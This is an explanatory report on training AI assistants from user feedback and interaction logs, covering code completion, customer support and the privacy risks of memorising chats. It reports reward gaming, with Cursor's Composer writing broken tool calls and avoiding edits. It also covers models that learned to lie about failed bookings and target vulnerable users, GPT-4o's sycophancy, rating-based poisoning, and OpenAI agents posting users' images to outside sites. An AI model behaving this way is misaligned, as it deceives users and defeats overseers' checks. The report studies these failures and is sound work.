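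GitHub has a similar feature in Copilot, called next edit suggestions. According to GitHub, it first trained a model for this on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model did worse than a general model with no extra training. It rarely edited unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and the moments when the code should be left alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and the first model trained on them beat the general models. A small set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less selective one.

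GitHub ran an A/B test of each 2025 release against the version then in use. The last column below multiplies the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | no change |
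| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

Like Cursor's model, GitHub's May and November models interrupted people less but did not get more suggestions accepted. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, and none was good enough to replace the May model. The November release beat the May model and also had shorter prompts and faster responses.

A high acceptance rate can also be misleading because short, simple suggestions are easy to accept. A closing bracket, for example, saves one keystroke. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this can favour large numbers of such suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep. A newer model for ordinary code completion raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. These gains are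 weak evidence for training on interaction data, though, because GitHub trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, on synthetic examples and with rewards for code quality, and used the behaviour of Copilot's users to measure the result.

### Training on the code that users kept

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains the model in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, on the code programmers finally write. When the editor requests a suggestion, the software stores the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits while both pieces stay unchanged and the programmer keeps working between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes either piece, the software takes whatever is now between them as the training target. If the model suggested "return total" and the programmer ended up with "return round(total, 2)", the model trains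 on the second version. This works whether the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion.

The text in the gap is often too long, because a programmer may have written twenty lines where a useful suggestion would offer one. A larger language model therefore cuts it down to the next logical unit. Another check discards broken code, passwords and personal details, and samples where the checking model gives a different answer on whether a suggestion was needed. The team also adds one sample with an empty target for every ten others, to train the model to sometimes suggest nothing. With more empty samples than that, the model made too few suggestions.

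The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the answers come from a person who needed the code to work, not from an older model. These answers aren't always good. Dong and colleagues point out that the final code may be a quick workaround the programmer meant to replace later.

The base model was DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, further trained on 500 billion tokens of code. After fine-tuning on conventional data, developers at Tencent Cloud accepted 25.7% of the model's suggestions. With 50,000 Echo samples, that share rose to 35.7% over five months. The share of all code that the model wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the new model made fewer or shorter suggestions.

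The five-month figure is a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence than an A/B test. During those months the team kept changing how it extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the samples, and the product and its users may have changed too. Users' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) covers votes on pairs of anonymous models that stayed the same over time. The share of votes rating both answers bad rose 1.5 to 3.75 percentage points a month, depending on the language. Echo's true gain is larger than 10 points if Tencent's programmers became harder to please at a similar pace, and smaller if they got used to the tool and accepted more.

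Dong and colleagues also gave the model to users outside Tencent. Its acceptance rate among them was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the conventional version. The rate was higher in every programming language they list, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff.

One experiment varied the amount of training data from 30,000 to 200,000 samples, using only Python code. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its text matches a reference text, rose with the amount of data, apart from a few dips, and hadn't levelled off at 200,000 samples. This shows that more data makes the model write more like its users, but because the test was offline, it doesn't show how many more suggestions they would accept.

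### Assistants that carry out whole tasks

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, plans and carries out changes across many files. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training it mainly on simulated coding sessions. Simulations can reproduce the computer well but the user poorly, so Cursor also trains on real users' responses. According to Jackson and colleagues' article on Composer, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their responses into rewards, and updates all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if no result is significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

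Cursor reports A/B tests of Composer 1.5 on users of its Auto setting, which lets Cursor choose the model. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. These gains are far smaller than Echo's, but Echo started from a small, older model with a lot of room to improve, while Composer 1.5 had already been trained heavily in simulation. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and says that rewards from real use are noisy enough to need very large batches.

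Google ran the best-designed test of a coding assistant. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version trained on the company's internal data. In September 2025, about 29,000 of Google's developers used one or the other for seven working days without knowing which. With the customised model, they needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted, and the code they accepted was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final submission. The acceptance rate rose by only 4.5%, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the benefit.

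Interaction data was one of many sources of training data for this model. The training set contained about a trillion tokens, including internal code, documentation and code reviews. Google's editor also records every editing action, so when a programmer's build fails and later succeeds, the edits in between become an example of how to fix that error. In the last stage of training, Google used human-reviewed logs of suggestions that developers had accepted, rejected or rewritten. Google's code relies heavily on private libraries that ordinary Gemini was not trained on, so a company that uses common public tools would probably gain less.

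Google's first attempt made the model much worse at general tasks. The team had taken the finished pre-trained model and simply continued training it on internal data. Kini and colleagues report these scores on three tests of general coding ability:

| Model | Data science | Code from a plain-language request | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Internal data added after pre-training | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
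| Internal data added earlier, mixed with original data | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Training on narrow data moves the weights towards that data, and nothing in the process preserves the old abilities. Google recovered most of the loss by starting from an earlier stage of pre-training and mixing in some of the original data. The repaired model still scored below the original on all three tests.

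### Customer support

Two companies have published detailed results from customer service. At T-Tech, human operators handle requests in a program that records their clicks and messages. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, trained a model with seven billion weights to predict the operator's next action. Operators then accepted or corrected each of its important suggestions. A second model, the critic, learned from those decisions to estimate how likely an operator is to accept an action. The system now carries out an action by itself only if the critic's estimate is high enough, and otherwise leaves it to a person.

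In an A/B test with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system reduced operators' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds when they worked alone to 139 seconds. It completed 45% of conversations without an operator, and blind graders found no significant difference in how correctly it resolved requests. The reduction was 16% compared with T-Tech's older scripted chatbot, which is the fairer guide for the many companies that already have such a chatbot.

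Operators accepted 92% of the model's decisions to transfer a chat but only 51% of its written replies. Training on 40,000 operator corrections in addition to 170,000 ordinary logged actions raised accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% in situations where operators had rejected the model's suggestion, with almost no loss elsewhere. However, rejections are unreliable labels, because 37.2% of those in a sample from four days of use were due to the operator's preferences or to optional steps.

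Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its support chats with a cheaper model of its own. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from Google's open Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights, trained it on past support conversations, and then trained it for five rounds on its own mistakes. A strong outside model continuously inspected conversations, identified the first wrong decision in each failure and wrote a corrected version. The training method was a form of self-distillation that used this diagnosis and correction in place of a customer's complaint.

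Keeta served customers with its own smaller model and GPT-5.4 side by side, and compared the share of ratings that gave four or five stars. The first version of Keeta's model was 4.6 points behind GPT-5.4, and the gap widened to 8 points after one round of training. The last two versions were 0.3 and 1.7 points ahead, differences that could be due to chance, so training brought the smaller model level with GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues calculate that fully replacing GPT-5.4 would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%. The median reply from Keeta's model was also 27.7% faster.

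Imitating past conversations had made the model more capable but also more error-prone. It passed 93% of simulated cases, compared with 79% for untrained Gemma, but inspectors found confirmed errors in 6.42% of the cases, compared with 5.59% for Gemma. Later, the researchers tried to teach the same 280 corrections with standard methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the model only called tools, and they had to stop the run. After direct preference optimization, it transferred customers to a human in its first message and solved only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Its confirmed error rate was still slightly lower than the deployed model's (1.88% versus 1.97%), because it transferred customers before it had much chance to make a mistake.

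### Gaming the reward

Composer learned similar ways around its reward during training on live users. The model has to write a tool call in a fixed format to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Discarding those examples had the same effect as giving them a reward of zero. Cursor Tab also gives a reward of zero for showing nothing, but there it teaches the model useful restraint. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures.

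Composer also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it never wrote couldn't lower the score. This was harder to correct, because a question is often the right response to a vague request. While monitoring the model, Cursor noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

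Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make it easier to catch a model cheating, because people trying to get work done complain about it. That is true of a broken tool call, but not of behaviour that users like or can't see.

Rewards that don't come from users can also teach models unwanted habits. An early version of GitHub's completion model padded its suggestions with comments because the reward favoured longer suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Cursor's Composer 2 started writing its reasoning into code comments in simulated sessions. When Cursor finds habits like this, it adds extra rewards to discourage them.

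### Flattery and manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.

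Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users in this second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them the harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such a model would look normal to almost anyone testing it. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

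The remedies tested in the experiment worked only partly. Mixing in safety data improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the fine-tuned model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many real people would do the same.

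About six months later, a milder form of the problem reached real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

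OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the users' reactions. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up can't reveal the harm in a model that has learned to get them. The same caution applies to Cursor Tab's acceptance rate, although a bad line of code is much easier to notice than bad advice.

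OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after the rollout, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for flattery before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

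Offline tests can also miss improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), answers written with users' feedback resolved more of the problems users had raised, but a language model judge preferred the answers written without it.

### Learning from polite users

A model can also get worse when users mean well. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights and a LoRA, that trained every night on the attempts it had apparently got right that day. Its task was to buy products that matched customers' requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and it started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the training program was given data on which purchases were really correct, the score reached 62 within a week and was still 61 after a year.

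Without that knowledge, the gains didn't last. When the model judged its own attempts after seeing the customer's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Kongsilp then used a separate model to read the customers' reactions, but it mistook polite goodbyes for approval. One customer, for whom the model had bought nothing, thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the model learned from that attempt as if it had succeeded. After such lessons, three of the five runs collapsed on the first day. Dana's chat would also have looked like a success if she had thanked the shop's assistant for its wrong answer and given up on the lamp.

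An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs stayed near the best possible score for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were mostly correct but came at only about two a day. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

In a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the model worked as a customer-service agent. Customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order, and they often thanked it when it hadn't. As a result, 80% of the training examples were failures, and the average success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights dropped from 23% to 4% in a month. Even when the model was trained only on true successes, the rate fell to 13%, because most of those successes came from airline bookings and the model got worse at other tasks.

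Across 97 WebShop runs, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.81. This is partly circular, since a collapsed model can produce only failures. The first night is a better test because every run began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. These models were very small, served simulated customers, and mostly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may be less fragile. Cursor and Keeta also test each new version on fixed cases before releasing it, which would catch such a collapse.

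### One user's ratings can reach everyone

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. Because every customer uses the same weights, a rating from one person can change the answers that others receive. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes experiments in which a user who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers changed what the model told other people. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the training data also contained honest feedback. The effect also carried over to conversations unlike those in which the user had given ratings.

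Limiting how much one account can contribute makes this harder, as does reviewing the examples before training. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's training data at 200 prompts per user, and Google has reviewers check the logs it trains on. Fast training cycles such as Cursor's leave no time for people to read the data, so they depend more on automatic filters and tests of the finished model.

### When prompting or retrieval is enough

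Prompting can match training when a strong general model lacks only rules that someone can write down. In the clearest case, Keeta, GPT-5.4 with the company's policies in its prompt passed 96.8% of the simulated cases, while Keeta's trained model passed 94.1%. Customers rated the two about the same. The untrained DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash also passed about 94%, though inspectors found more errors in their conversations. Training gave Keeta more speed and lower serving costs, but the savings don't account for research and extra staff. Even the trained model reads the current policies from its prompt, so Keeta can change a refund rule without retraining.

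At T-Tech, a small model trained on operators' actions chose the right action type 79.2% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, working from a prompt. However, each general model received only a single prompt. Borovkov and colleagues didn't build a system with all of the company's procedures written out, because they judged that it would take an enormous effort. Their result shows that training on operators' actions can take less effort than describing the work, but not that a description wouldn't work.

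Speed can also be a reason to fine-tune rather than rely on retrieval. For next edit suggestions, GitHub found that small general models were fast enough but poor, while large ones were accurate but too slow for someone who was typing. Retrieval doesn't solve this because it makes the prompt longer. For coding assistants in general, Kini and colleagues say that results from retrieval are mixed and depend on the quality of the search, but they didn't compare retrieval with their trained model. Cursor's and Tencent's reports don't include this comparison either, so it's unknown how much of their gains a good search over the user's own code would have provided.

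Dana's shop has none of these reasons to train. A general model that looks up the damage page would have given her the right answer, and customers can wait a second or two for a reply. At a few hundred chats a week, the shop would save little by running its own model, and it would have too few reactions to notice if training had made the model worse.

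## What happened when companies used raw private chats?

In the two best-documented cases, private data leaked from copies that a company had kept for its AI work, and probably not from a model's weights. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released a chatbot called Iruda that replied to people with messages real users had written to each other. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal systems had posted images from ChatGPT users on other websites. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deployed chatbot reproducing another user's chat from its weights, although such a case would be hard to recognise.

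### Iruda and the KakaoTalk messages

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that collected conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app. One of them gave dating advice to users who submitted excerpts from their chats. According to Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, that app had 2.3 million downloads, and its users didn't know that Scatter Lab was also using their messages to develop AI. The company never asked the other person in each chat for permission.

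Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old college student, and more than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In early January 2021, users complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist language. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on January 12 and fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April.

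The regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users. The company made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages, according to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the decision. It had also failed to destroy the personal information of people who had left the two apps, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

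Some of this text may have stayed in the trained model's weights, where it would reach a stranger only if the model wrote it out. Iruda's replies came instead from a database Scatter Lab had built of about 100 million KakaoTalk messages from women in their twenties. When someone wrote to Iruda, the software picked one of these messages and sent it word for word. People who thought they were chatting with an invented student were reading messages that real women had typed in private.

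Scatter Lab also exposed messages directly, without a chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, it shared AI models on GitHub in files that included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages revealed 22 first names, 34 places, and people's gender and relationships, such as friend or lover. The Future of Privacy Forum says the places did not include districts or neighbourhoods, but Jo says they did. An acquaintance might be able to recognise someone from a first name, a neighbourhood and a relationship, but rarely from a first name and a city. Anyone could download the files while they were online, and removing them from GitHub did not delete any copies people had already made.

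### Where the leaked names and addresses came from

Kim reports that Iruda's answers included the names, addresses and bank account numbers of app users, and that this is how the public learned where Scatter Lab had got its data.

The response database explains these answers better than memorisation does. If someone asks Iruda where she lives, the software looks for a message that fits the question, and one in which a real woman told a friend her address would fit very well. The model only has to judge that the message suits the conversation. It doesn't need to have memorised the address, because the software copies the message word for word, including any house or bank account number.

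The details could have come from Iruda's weights only if it wrote its own replies, and neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor Jo describes it doing so. Even a model that writes its own text has trouble with long numbers, because it must get every digit right. If it gives each correct digit of a 12-digit account number a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole number about 7% of the time (0.8 to the power of 12).

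This explanation is very likely, but no public evidence confirms it. Kim doesn't quote the replies, and neither account of the decision mentions the regulator matching a leaked reply to a database entry. The finding that names and addresses had not been removed applies to the training messages, so Scatter Lab may have filtered the database to some extent. Finding a leaked account number in the database would largely settle the question.

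The source of a leak determines how a company can fix it. Scatter Lab could have stopped any particular reply by deleting one message from the database, without retraining the model. Removing names, addresses and account numbers from those 100 million messages before launch would have prevented most of the reported leaks, even if the weights still held some of those details. But Iruda would still have shown strangers the rest of what women had written in private.

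### OpenAI and the 53 images

OpenAI trains its models partly on what people send to ChatGPT. On September 25, 2026, it announced that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the announcement, reports that the vast majority of the data didn't come from users. But OpenAI found 53 instances of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," OpenAI said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.

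It's unclear how many images or people this affected. Some news outlets reported 53 images, but according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the number could also refer to 53 users, each with several pictures. OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images, or whether they showed real people or were AI-generated.

The links were unlisted, which normally means a page doesn't appear in a site's public listings but anyone with its address can open it. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest at the time of the announcement.

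The images came from users who had not opted out of training, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*. ChatGPT's consumer accounts allow training unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless an administrator opts in. Many of the affected users may never have changed the setting, although The Brussels Times describes them as having agreed to training.

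Before training, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it cannot link the images back to the accounts they came from. If so, it cannot directly notify the affected users. A photo of someone's face can also identify them even after the account name is removed. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal details may survive the process, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

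*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's own training data. They had access to the files themselves, so no model had to reproduce an image from memory. A company could therefore train a model that memorises nothing and still have this kind of leak if agents can reach its training data.

OpenAI says the agents posted the images before it added safeguards in response to an earlier incident, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It says it has since tested its systems for ways that data could get out and added monitoring. It posts its findings in a running statement, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI is reviewing the agents' logs backwards, month by month, and expects this to take months. The total of 53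 was a count to date and could rise, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer one.

### Leaks that have nothing to do with training

Chats also leak from services for reasons unrelated to training. Most of the cases below come from *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which argues that privacy research pays too much attention to memorisation.

| Date | Service | What became visible | Cause |
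|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | Names, email and billing addresses, and partial card details of some paying users | Software bug |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Over a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys | Database open to the public |
| February 2025 | OmniGPT | More than 34 million messages, and data from over 30,000 accounts | Security breach |
| July 2025 | Meta AI | Other users' prompts and the chatbot's answers | Security flaw |
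| 2025 | ChatGPT and Grok | Chats that users had shared by link, including over 370,000 from Grok | Search engines listed the shared pages |

The ChatGPT bug was in a cache, which temporarily stores recently used data to make a service faster. For about nine hours, some subscribers could see other people's details, including the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. South Korea's regulator, which had fined Scatter Lab, found that 687 of those affected were in the country. It concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures normally expected of a company, according to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*. It fined OpenAI only for reporting the leak late.

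Users had created the public pages for the shared chats themselves, by pressing a button to send a conversation to a friend or colleague. Many didn't expect that strangers could find the pages through a search engine.

An engineer can fix a cache bug without changing how the company uses its chats. In the cases of Iruda and the 53 images, however, Scatter Lab and OpenAI exposed people's data because they had kept it to build AI. Neither case has an obvious place in Mireshghallah and Li's table of privacy incidents. The table has separate categories for leaks of training data stored in the model, leaks in which the model plays no direct part, and agents that pass on data they can access while working. OpenAI's case comes closest to the last category, but the images belonged to people who had nothing to do with the agents' tasks.

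Training on chats also gives a company a reason to keep them longer. Mireshghallah and Li report that when Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, it extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who didn't opt out. A breach in the fourth year would expose chats that the company would previously have deleted, even if no model had memorised them.

### Has a chatbot recited another user's chat?

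No public case seems to show a deployed chatbot reciting another user's chat from its weights. Mireshghallah and Li name real companies and dates for breaches of stored chats, but they cite only research studies for leaks from weights. They also mention Samsung employees who leaked company secrets through ChatGPT. Those employees gave the secrets to OpenAI, which is different from ChatGPT repeating them to someone else.

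In 2024, a ChatGPT user reported finding conversations in his history that he hadn't written. OpenAI said that someone had taken over his account and logged in from Sri Lanka, according to an Ars Technica article listed in the AI Incident Database. Even without that explanation, unfamiliar entries in a chat history would suggest a mix-up of accounts or records rather than a model reproducing its training data. Memorized text would appear inside an answer to the user's own question.

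The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this never happens. A person who sees a stranger's name and address in an answer would probably assume the chatbot made them up, as chatbots often do, and the stranger would almost never see the answer. Only the company could compare its chatbot's answers with its training data on a large scale, and it would have little reason to publish a match. Some large companies have also only recently started training on users' chats by default, including Anthropic in 2025 and GitHub in April 2026.

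There are also reasons to think that models rarely repeat private chats word for word. Mireshghallah and Li argue that models seldom reproduce a pre-training passage exactly unless it appeared several times in the data, and a single chat usually appears once. They found that nearly half of 1,322 AI privacy papers published between 2016 and 2025 dealt with leaks of training data, which they consider far too many given where harm has occurred.

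But they make an exception for fine-tuning, where small datasets and repeated passes over the data create a real risk of memorisation. They think researchers have studied this risk too little.

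## How does a fine-tuned model come to repeat a user's words?

A fine-tuned model repeats a user's words when training has made each word so likely, given the words before it, that the model reproduces the whole passage. Training lowers the loss on private text just as it does on any other text, and for a phone number that requires learning the number itself.

### From one token to a whole phone number

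As in the example of the 12-digit account number, the probability that a model produces a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the model produces a ten-token string about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). At 0.5 each, it does so about once in a thousand attempts, and at 0.1 each about once in ten billion, the same as guessing when every token is one random digit. Training that raises each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the whole string more than 350 times as likely.

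Training pushes up the score of each correct next token, and pushes hardest when the model gave that token a low probability. If that probability is p, the push is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the training text is Dana's request to send the lamp to 17 Alder Lane. The model might give "to" a probability of 0.9 after "send the lamp", so the push is about 0.1. Nothing in the earlier text makes "17" or "Alder" likely, so each gets a push close to 1.

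Thousands of customers report broken goods in similar phrases, so a model that learns the pattern from some of their chats predicts the others better. Other customers' addresses don't help it predict Dana's, so it can learn hers only by memorising it. *TRAP* (2026), a study of what makes fine-tuned models memorise, describes memorisation as "the fit of what records do not share". It found more memorisation when a secret couldn't be worked out from the rest of the record, and in rare kinds of record within an otherwise easy dataset. So the model is probably more likely to memorise the words of a customer who mentions a hip operation to a lamp shop than those of one of the many who ask where a parcel is.

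Whether a model repeats a user's words also depends on how the product picks tokens. Chat products usually pick partly at random. Software that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) can reproduce strings that the model has learned much less firmly than random picking would require. For example, if the right token is the most likely one at each of ten steps, with a probability of 0.4 each time, random picking produces the whole string about once in 10,000 attempts, while greedy decoding produces it every time.

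A fine-tuned model can repeat a training record word for word or reveal only part of it, as Savine (2024) shows in *AI Safety* with Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The training data was about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects, and in one run it included the same report 16 times. Given the first half of that report, with randomness turned almost off, the model reproduced the rest word for word. With more randomness, it correctly named one of the three drugs and left out the other two.

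### Whose tokens the company trains on

A chat log contains messages from both the user and the assistant, and the company chooses whose tokens count in the training loss. According to Mintlify's *sft trainer*, a guide to a popular fine-tuning library from Hugging Face, the library by default counts only the answer when the data comes as pairs of prompt and answer, but counts everything when the data is plain text. For chats, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that limits the loss to the assistant's messages. A team that converts its chats to plain text and trains with the default settings will therefore also train the model to write users' messages.

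For Dana's chat, the options look like this:

| What the company trains on | Tokens that count | Dana's details among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chat as plain text | Every message | Order number, address, hip operation |
| The logged answers | The assistant's messages | The address, which the assistant repeated |
| New answers, with a reward | Whatever the model now writes in reply to Dana | Any detail the model repeats |

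Training on the whole chat should carry by far the most risk, because it includes Dana's own message. The model can't predict her address there, so every token of it causes a large weight update. When the assistant's reply repeats the address a few lines later, a pre-trained model can already copy it from the chat with a probability close to 1, so the update is small. Training on the reply mostly reinforces repeating an address that a customer has just given, which is what the shop wants.

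This protection is lost if an answer contains a detail missing from the text before it. A support worker may read a phone number off the customer's account page and type it into the chat. Software may also cut the oldest messages from a long conversation to save space, including the one where the customer gave the address that the answer repeats. The model then has nothing to copy from, so it can only learn the detail by memorizing it.

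#### Training with a reward

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model sometimes memorises users' messages during reinforcement learning, even though the messages are only context and the reward applies to what the model writes. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn in its chat format, so it had to make up the question as well as the answer.

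Barbero and colleagues found questions copied word for word from the training set among 100,000 texts produced this way. They also calculated that many of the training questions had become more probable after the reinforcement learning. Some had gone from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still only one chance in 100,000. They don't know what causes the increase.

They ran a similar test on OLMo 2, a fully open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Searching for nearly identical strings found almost no copies of the training data. Comparing texts by meaning found at least ten times as many, including multiple-choice questions that the model had reproduced with different wrong options. Such near-copies would be useful to someone trying to steal a competitor's training data. But a phone number copied with different digits reveals nothing, so the search for nearly identical strings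 is the better guide to this kind of privacy risk.

Neither test used private text. The method also requires control over the chat format, which makers of closed products don't give users, though Barbero and colleagues note that faking the markers may be possible. Their results show that keeping users' messages out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns none of their content.

### How often researchers got the details back

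The usual extraction test gives a fine-tuned model the text that came just before a private detail and checks whether it continues with the detail. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, ran it on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. They trained two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times. The test used greedy decoding and counted a number only if every digit was right:

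| Model | 1 copy of the email | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The rate for a single copy is alarming, but it may overstate the effect of one exposure. Al Sahili and colleagues give no figure for the same models before fine-tuning, and the pre-training data may have included the Enron emails. An employee's number can also appear at the foot of many emails, so a model may have been exposed to it more than once even if a particular email containing it occurs only once.

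In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) looked for the number of copies at which extraction begins. They added between 1 and 50 copies of each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a training set with 75,000 other examples, then used LoRA to fine-tune four models of one to two billion weights. Each copy had the text before the contact detail as the prompt and the detail as the answer, so the model could not copy the detail from the prompt, and every token of the detail counted toward the training loss.

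The share of details extracted rose sharply with repetition, but the number of copies needed varied by model. Extraction recovered few of the details from Llama-3.2-1B with one or two copies, 16.4% with 5, 64.4% with 10 and 94.7% with 20. Google's Gemma-2-2B was easier to extract from, at 46.9% with 5 copies and 88.1% with 10. Gemma-3-1B, a newer model from the same family, stayed near zero up to 10 copies and reached 61.7% at 50. The fourth model, VaultGemma, which Google had pre-trained with differential privacy, reached 45.8% at 50.

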